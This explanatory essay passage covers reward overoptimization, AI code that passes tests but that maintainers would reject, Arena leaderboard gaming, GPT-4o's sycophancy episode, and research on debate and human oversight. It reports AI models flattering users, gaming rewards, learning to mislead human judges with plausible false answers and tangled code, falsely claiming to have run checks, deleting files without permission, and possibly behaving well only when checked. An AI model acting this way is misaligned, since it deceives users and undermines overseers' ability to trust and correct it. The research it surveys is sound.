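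Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. If the proxy score is the true score plus noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy will have a true score about 1 point above average. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but the true score still goes up. For it to go down, the proxy has to be wrong in a particular way about unusual answers, as with the reward model that had never been trained on a 900-word reply. Gao and colleagues thought this was mostly what happened in their experiments. They had also seen real systems give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

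Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original system had roughly the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues calculated that periodically training a new proxy on fresh verdicts should help, if their curve holds in each round. This fits DeepMind's experience with its tower builders.

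However, the gold judge in these experiments was a model, so the experiments measured only how far the proxy diverged from that judge. If people prefer answers that merely look right, human labels are wrong too, an error these experiments could not detect. The language models were also too weak to exploit the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can.

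Later researchers found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Some training methods adjust a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of people's. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly took the proxy as given and didn't examine how much further training its preference data could support. It treats the amount of human data and the distance $d$ as two separate budgets. This separation is useful in practice because a developer can't see the peak from the proxy score and has to decide when to buy more human verdicts.

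### Code that passes its tests

In software, the proxy is often a set of tests, short programs that run new code on sample inputs and check the results. Open-source projects also have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change and have to look after the code afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare test results with the maintainers' decisions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early comparison of test scores with human judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge.

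Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast is less dramatic than it first seems. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

In that study METR's own staff judged the code, and they knew an AI had written it. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects, who reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and most had already passed its tests.

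Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose code they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

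Some of the rejected code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some had passed without fixing the problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models may do better.

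The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is well established, but it isn't clear that it is growing. Tests can overstate quality even when nobody trains a system to pass them, because they don't cover things like documentation. If training on tests were widening the gap, test scores should be rising faster than maintainers' acceptance. METR found that they rose faster by 9.6 points a year, but chance could plausibly have produced that difference. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

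Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict to serve as a benchmark, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix and not every correct one. METR saw little of this in its own small sample, where maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 problems and would have accepted it for only one.

One response is to write the maintainer's standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that does this, built by Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. More than 20 maintainers helped build the first version, which had 150 tasks that each took about 40 hours to create. A solution passes only if it has no "blockers", which are faults the maintainers said would make them refuse a change outright. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests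 with a rubric from the maintainers. The rubric covers whether the code works, leaves the rest of the program intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

Cognition reports that the first version of FrontierCode had an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 20 out of 100 bad solutions, FrontierCode would wrongly pass about 4. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Like the first version, it grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison. That score is not directly comparable with METR's figures, because FrontierCode uses deliberately hard problems.

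Maintainers judge once, when they write the rubric, and the benchmark can then grade any number of models. But a rubric contains only the objections its writers thought of. A maintainer who reads a new solution can object to something no model had done before, such as 400 lines of needless error handling. Developers are now trying to raise their models' FrontierCode scores, so somebody will have to keep asking maintainers whether they would merge the solutions that pass.

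### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena still relies on human judges. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By May 2025, when it was called LMArena, it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models (LMArena, 2025).

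The votes become ratings through the same kind of formula as in the reward models described earlier, on a different scale:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A program finds the ratings $R$ that best fit all the votes. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, the formula predicts that A will beat C four times in five.

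Claude Fable 5 led the main ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 points, and Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That 18-point gap means Claude Fable 5 should win about 52.6% of decisive votes between them. The leader's score had a margin of error of 5 points, so its 2-point lead over second place was effectively a tie. When the best models are this close, a small advantage can move a model up many places.

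Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some companies had such an advantage. They analysed about 2 million contests between 243 models. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledged. They made four main complaints:

- **Private testing.** Some companies could try many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.
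- **Unequal data.** Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 open-weight models, which anybody can download, had received less than a third between them.
- **Training for the test.** Visitors often ask the same things, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Companies with more data could prepare for them.
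- **Silent retirement.** The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the models without announcing it, which can distort the ratings as visitors' requests change.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. To show that luck alone can raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on requests taken from the Arena, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Between these two versions, the score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. So the extra data made the model better at handling the kinds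 of requests Arena's visitors make, with no sign of a more general improvement.

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It said the difference between the two scores for the same model was noise, since their margins of error overlapped, and pointed out that the experiment with training data had used a language model as the judge instead of human votes. Arena calculated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from simulations, but these figures were inconsistent. One passage of their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and another at about 50 points for 20.

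Arena's figure is about what luck would produce. If the typical error in a score is 5 points, the luckiest of 50 identical models will score about 11 points too high. If the error is 11 points, roughly what it was for Cohere's two copies, the luckiest will score about 25 points too high. Fresh votes correct this, because the winner is unlikely to be so lucky again. But the versions a company tests aren't usually identical. The favourite out of 27 may be the most capable, or it may just have the most cheerful tone and the neatest layout. More votes won't remove an advantage that comes from tone and layout, because visitors really prefer them.

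Arena argued that helping companies find their best models is good. That is true as long as the model that visitors like best is also the best one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the operators had ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the low scores. Arena did promise that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but not for companies choosing versions that please voters.

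IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena earns money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers whose models it ranks. It also trains models on the votes it collects. In October it said that 5 million votes, together with written criteria, had helped lift an image model to second place on its live leaderboard. New voters evidently liked the model's pictures, but we can't tell from their votes whether the pictures also improved in ways that voters don't notice.

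Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that also takes account of whether answers are factually correct. In October it published an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 real sessions, to detect failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. Arena also continues to find faults in the votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two that it now corrects for: visitors in one kind of contest favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

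The new measures also need correcting. Arena's score for "steerability" used to record how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score. Arena changed the rule in September, after noticing that the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for being right the first time.

### When approval became the reward

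Visitors to Arena know they are judging a contest, whereas ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are usually in the middle of something else. In April 2025, OpenAI made these users' ratings part of a model's training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's main account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. It trains these updates with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a reasonable addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

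Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so the change in weighting alone makes training push the model towards flattery.

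Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it.

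OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few experts had doubts they couldn't fully explain. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from people's usage and reports. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

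The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this failure, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win. Both the test and the training also measured approval soon after the answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Somebody who asks whether to quit a job may give an enthusiastic yes a thumbs-up, and that rating stays in the data even if they regret quitting a month later.

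Better coverage can solve much of the problem with software tests. METR's agents wrote poor documentation because no test checked it, and FrontierCode's rubric shows how to add such checks. Flattery is harder to fix with more user ratings, because the ratings correctly showed that users liked the answers, and more of them would have shown the same thing. OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence, from people who considered both how the model should behave and whether they enjoyed its reply.

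OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to the opinions of people who had spent time with the model. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version before everyone else, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, which is a point in favour of considered human judgement. But this is a single case, remembered because the launch went badly. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they also had doubts about four of the five earlier updates, and none of those caused trouble, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem. Expert testing also takes time, and OpenAI releases updates often.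 A company could find out how far to trust its testers by having them record a verdict and their reasons before each launch, then comparing the verdict with what users report a few months later.

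## What can people judge when the work exceeds their own ability?

OpenAI's testers judged replies that they could have written themselves. Machines now also do work that few people could do, and saying "we'll know it when we see it" about such work assumes that judges can recognise quality beyond their own ability. Sometimes they can. DeepMind's raters recognised steady towers that they might have struggled to stack, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. It is less clear that people can recognise a good scientific theory, or a sound plan for controlling a powerful AI system, if they couldn't have come up with it.

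### Is judging easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and Leike hoped that AI could do much of it while people checked the results.

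Leike also gives the example of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% of decisions by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then only about 0.39, and the second committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the first accepted. The reviewers evidently learned something in their 12 hours, but their agreement doesn't show that they picked the best research.

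Leike accepted that there are exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check what a pill contains without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. Deliberately hidden flaws may also be much harder to find than honest mistakes. If a judge can't risk running a program because they suspect it contains a trap, writing a new program may be easier than finding the trap.

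John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such cases are normal. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense. Such a client also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and may not notice afterwards that anything went wrong. Failing to notice is the worst of these problems, because people usually improve a product by seeing what fails and fixing it.

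In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the argument to household goods. He argues that most of them have flaws that would have been worth paying to fix, but buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. One reader reported instead that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features.

Both sides can be right about the same purchase. Suppose a restaurant owner with no programming skills orders a booking website. The owner can make a test booking and see whether it arrives, as Leike would expect. But the site may store customers' card numbers where any intruder can read them. The owner has no reason to check for this, and so may be very happy with the site until someone steals the numbers.

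The dispute is therefore largely about how often serious flaws go unnoticed. Another comment on Wentworth's post points out that a good code reviewer asks for a simpler version of anything too hard to follow. This catches flaws in confusing code, but not in code that the reviewer wrongly thinks is fine. Leike has a good reply about research, which is that if people could recognise only the solutions they could find themselves, anyone who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince anybody else. Wentworth doesn't require clients to be full experts, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

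Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the answer depends on how a field checks its results, and distinguishes three kinds of work:

- **"Number-go-up" work** has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text.
- **Normal science** has experiments, or formal methods such as mathematical proof, that can show an idea to be wrong.
- **Conceptual research** has neither when people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue. Examples include philosophy and much speculation about the future.

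Carlsmith considers people fairly good at judging normal science and much worse at judging conceptual research, where disagreements persist for centuries. The two differ in how people check the work, not in how much thought it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions. Alignment research includes both.

AI has already done well on alignment tasks that can be scored. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce failures such as deception, and that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. That method was also effective in a separate audit of the model's behaviour and on a model 4.5 times as large, so the agents had done more than learn to raise one score.

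Deciding what to research next is harder to score. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested whether people and models could recognise a human researcher's correction when choosing between two research plans. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs, who could use an AI assistant, chose correctly 73.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored about 60% to 64%, depending on the setup. People seem to have an advantage, but the study treats the human correction as the right answer, so part of the advantage may be that researchers think alike.

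A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. An experiment can produce a clear result and still not measure what the researchers think it measures. If so, Carlsmith's categories describe parts of a project better than whole projects.

### Errors that convince

People may also get worse at judging a system as it learns what they approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

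The researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward model based on either people's judgements of similar answers or Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for each program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code on tests of their own. They earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count the mistakes:

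| Task and reward | All verdicts wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, judges were right less than half the time once the model had been trained. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but had a flaw a judge could easily find.

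The time limits made the judges' job very hard, since few people can read passages averaging nearly 4,000 words in three minutes. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increase in errors by themselves. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

The question-answering results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut most passages short, leaving about 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they could reward arguments that sounded right without being able to check them.

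Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model, complete passages and a reward model that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages as in the original study, the model learned little, but the conflict didn't return, so the original effect also depended on other details of the setup. The original study's first author replied that the reward model's limited information reflected earlier experiments in which human judges couldn't read the whole text.

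Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model, but they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of its prompts. Their work greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval produces this effect. It doesn't change the finding that the judges, who had the full passages, still approved more of the wrong answers. Apparently, a system that can't find the truth can learn to persuade people if it is rewarded for persuasion.

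*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on human feedback, a model received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its answers. It also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and made more statements that were true but misleading. Satisfaction can therefore rise while honesty falls, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

### What a proof checker settles

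In mathematics, people can hand much of the judging to a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A person or an AI system must first write the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. After that, the proof's length and persuasiveness don't matter, and a mathematician who could never have found the proof doesn't need to follow it.

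The mathematician still has to read the theorem. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version says that for every whole number $n \geq 0$ there is a whole number $p \geq 0$ such that

$$p > n \ \text{ and both } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}.$$

Now suppose the system writes this instead:

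$$\text{if } p > n, \ \text{then both } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}.$$

The second version can be proved trivially by choosing $p = 0$. Since 0 is never greater than $n$, the condition after "if" is never met and the statement is true. Lean will correctly accept this proof, although it shows nothing about primes.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks familiar may not mean what a mathematician expects. The work of judging such a proof divides up like this:

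| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | The checker decides |
| Does the formal statement say what we meant? | People read the statement and its definitions |
| Is the result important? | Mathematicians judge |

This leaves people much less to check, because a statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof fills hundreds. People can also test the statement by checking whether easy consequences follow from it. For example, the correct version immediately implies that some such pair lies above 1,000, but the faulty version doesn't. Importance is harder to test, because Lean accepts a proof that 17 + 26 = 43 as readily as a proof of a theorem that changes a field.

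Proof checking works less well outside mathematics because it is harder to state what should be proved. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of an AI system that proves a particular fridge is best for you, given your long-term values. A checker could confirm the steps, but you would have to decide whether the assumptions described your values correctly. The comment adds that even for software, stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

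### Helping the judge

When nobody can write down a formal statement, another model may still help a person judge an answer. It can criticise a particular sentence or line of code, and the person then only has to check whether the criticism is right. Leike reported that a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, on a task that wasn't especially hard for them.

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent looking for its weak point. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said nobody really knew how well such ideas would work and called for prototypes to find out.

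Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran one of the most careful recent tests with people. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The experiment went as follows:

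1. Each judge chose the statement that seemed true and said how confident they were. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.
2. The judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.
3. The judge chose again.

Before the debate, 41.3% of judges were right, and afterwards 57.6% were. In a comparison experiment, a single adviser argued for one statement, which was true in half the cases, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Having an opposing debater therefore seems to matter, although the two groups started at different levels of accuracy.

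The gain is encouraging but modest, because accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50% if people had learned nothing from the debate and all guessed. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without help. Carro and colleagues say the benefit extended to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance.

A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels of similar members discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in mixed panels. Among model judges, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

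Showing people a model's answer helps them less reliably. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did worse than raters without help. Raters who instead saw two opposing arguments did no better or worse than raters without help, whether the model was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments.

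In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

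Breaking a question into smaller ones raised people's accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but did not help them spot deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. If so, an assistant that divides up the work can leave out the most important part.

A related plan is to leave most questions to the model and send people only those it is likely to get wrong. Across the whole test, this raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to just 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in finding them. Improving human judgement won't help much without a way to identify the questions that need it.

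Debate may be more useful during training, when a system is learning to satisfy its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When the Gemini model also learned to criticise its own solutions for the judge, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly.

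This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In earlier runs the critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also restricted explanations that might have helped. The judge was a model throughout, so we don't know whether people would have been as easy to exploit.

### Waiting for the outcome

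People can sometimes judge work by its results, even when they can't assess the reasoning behind it. A patient can't tell whether the theory behind a drug is sound, but a trial can show whether people who take the drug live longer than those who don't. Checking results also protects against persuasive errors, since a well-written argument for a drug doesn't make it more effective.

The main cost is time. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years has to follow its patients for five years. Forecasts have the further problem that one result says little about the forecaster. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it stayed dry. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, often with the Brier score,

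$$\text{average of } (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who correctly gives a series of events a 70% chance will score about 0.21, while someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. Because luck affects each result, it takes about 84 independent forecasts for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. If all of them concern next year, we can tell the forecasters apart in a year. If each depends on how the last turned out, it could take 84.

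Carlsmith suggests asking an AI system to forecast events that have already happened but that its training data doesn't cover, so that researchers can score the forecasts immediately. They can do the same with recent scientific results, to see whether people who don't know the answer can reach it with the system's help. Success on such questions is evidence about how the system will do on new ones, but the new ones may be harder or of a different kind.

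An outcome also may not show whose work was good. In another example from the comments on Wentworth's post, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, a worker who made one connector can't tell whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project.

### Work that is out of reach

People who can't judge a piece of work often judge its source instead. Most readers can't check a string theory textbook, but they can find out who wrote it and whether physicists trust it. Carlsmith proposes a similar approach for AI. If people can check problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1, see whether it does well on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. This evidence is much weaker if the system might behave well only where it expects people to check.

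In the hardest cases, every method fails at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding judges doesn't correct these errors, and a critic or a debate helps only if it enables someone to see errors they had missed.

Neither a proof checker nor later events can settle some moral and philosophical questions, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. A long-term plan for a society does have outcomes, but they may come too late to help and may have too many causes to show whether the plan was good.

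Assessing whether a very capable AI system is safe to release involves most of these difficulties. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on other models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real situation. If AI systems help with this research, they could make errors that nobody detects, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. The developer might then learn only after release that the assessment was wrong.
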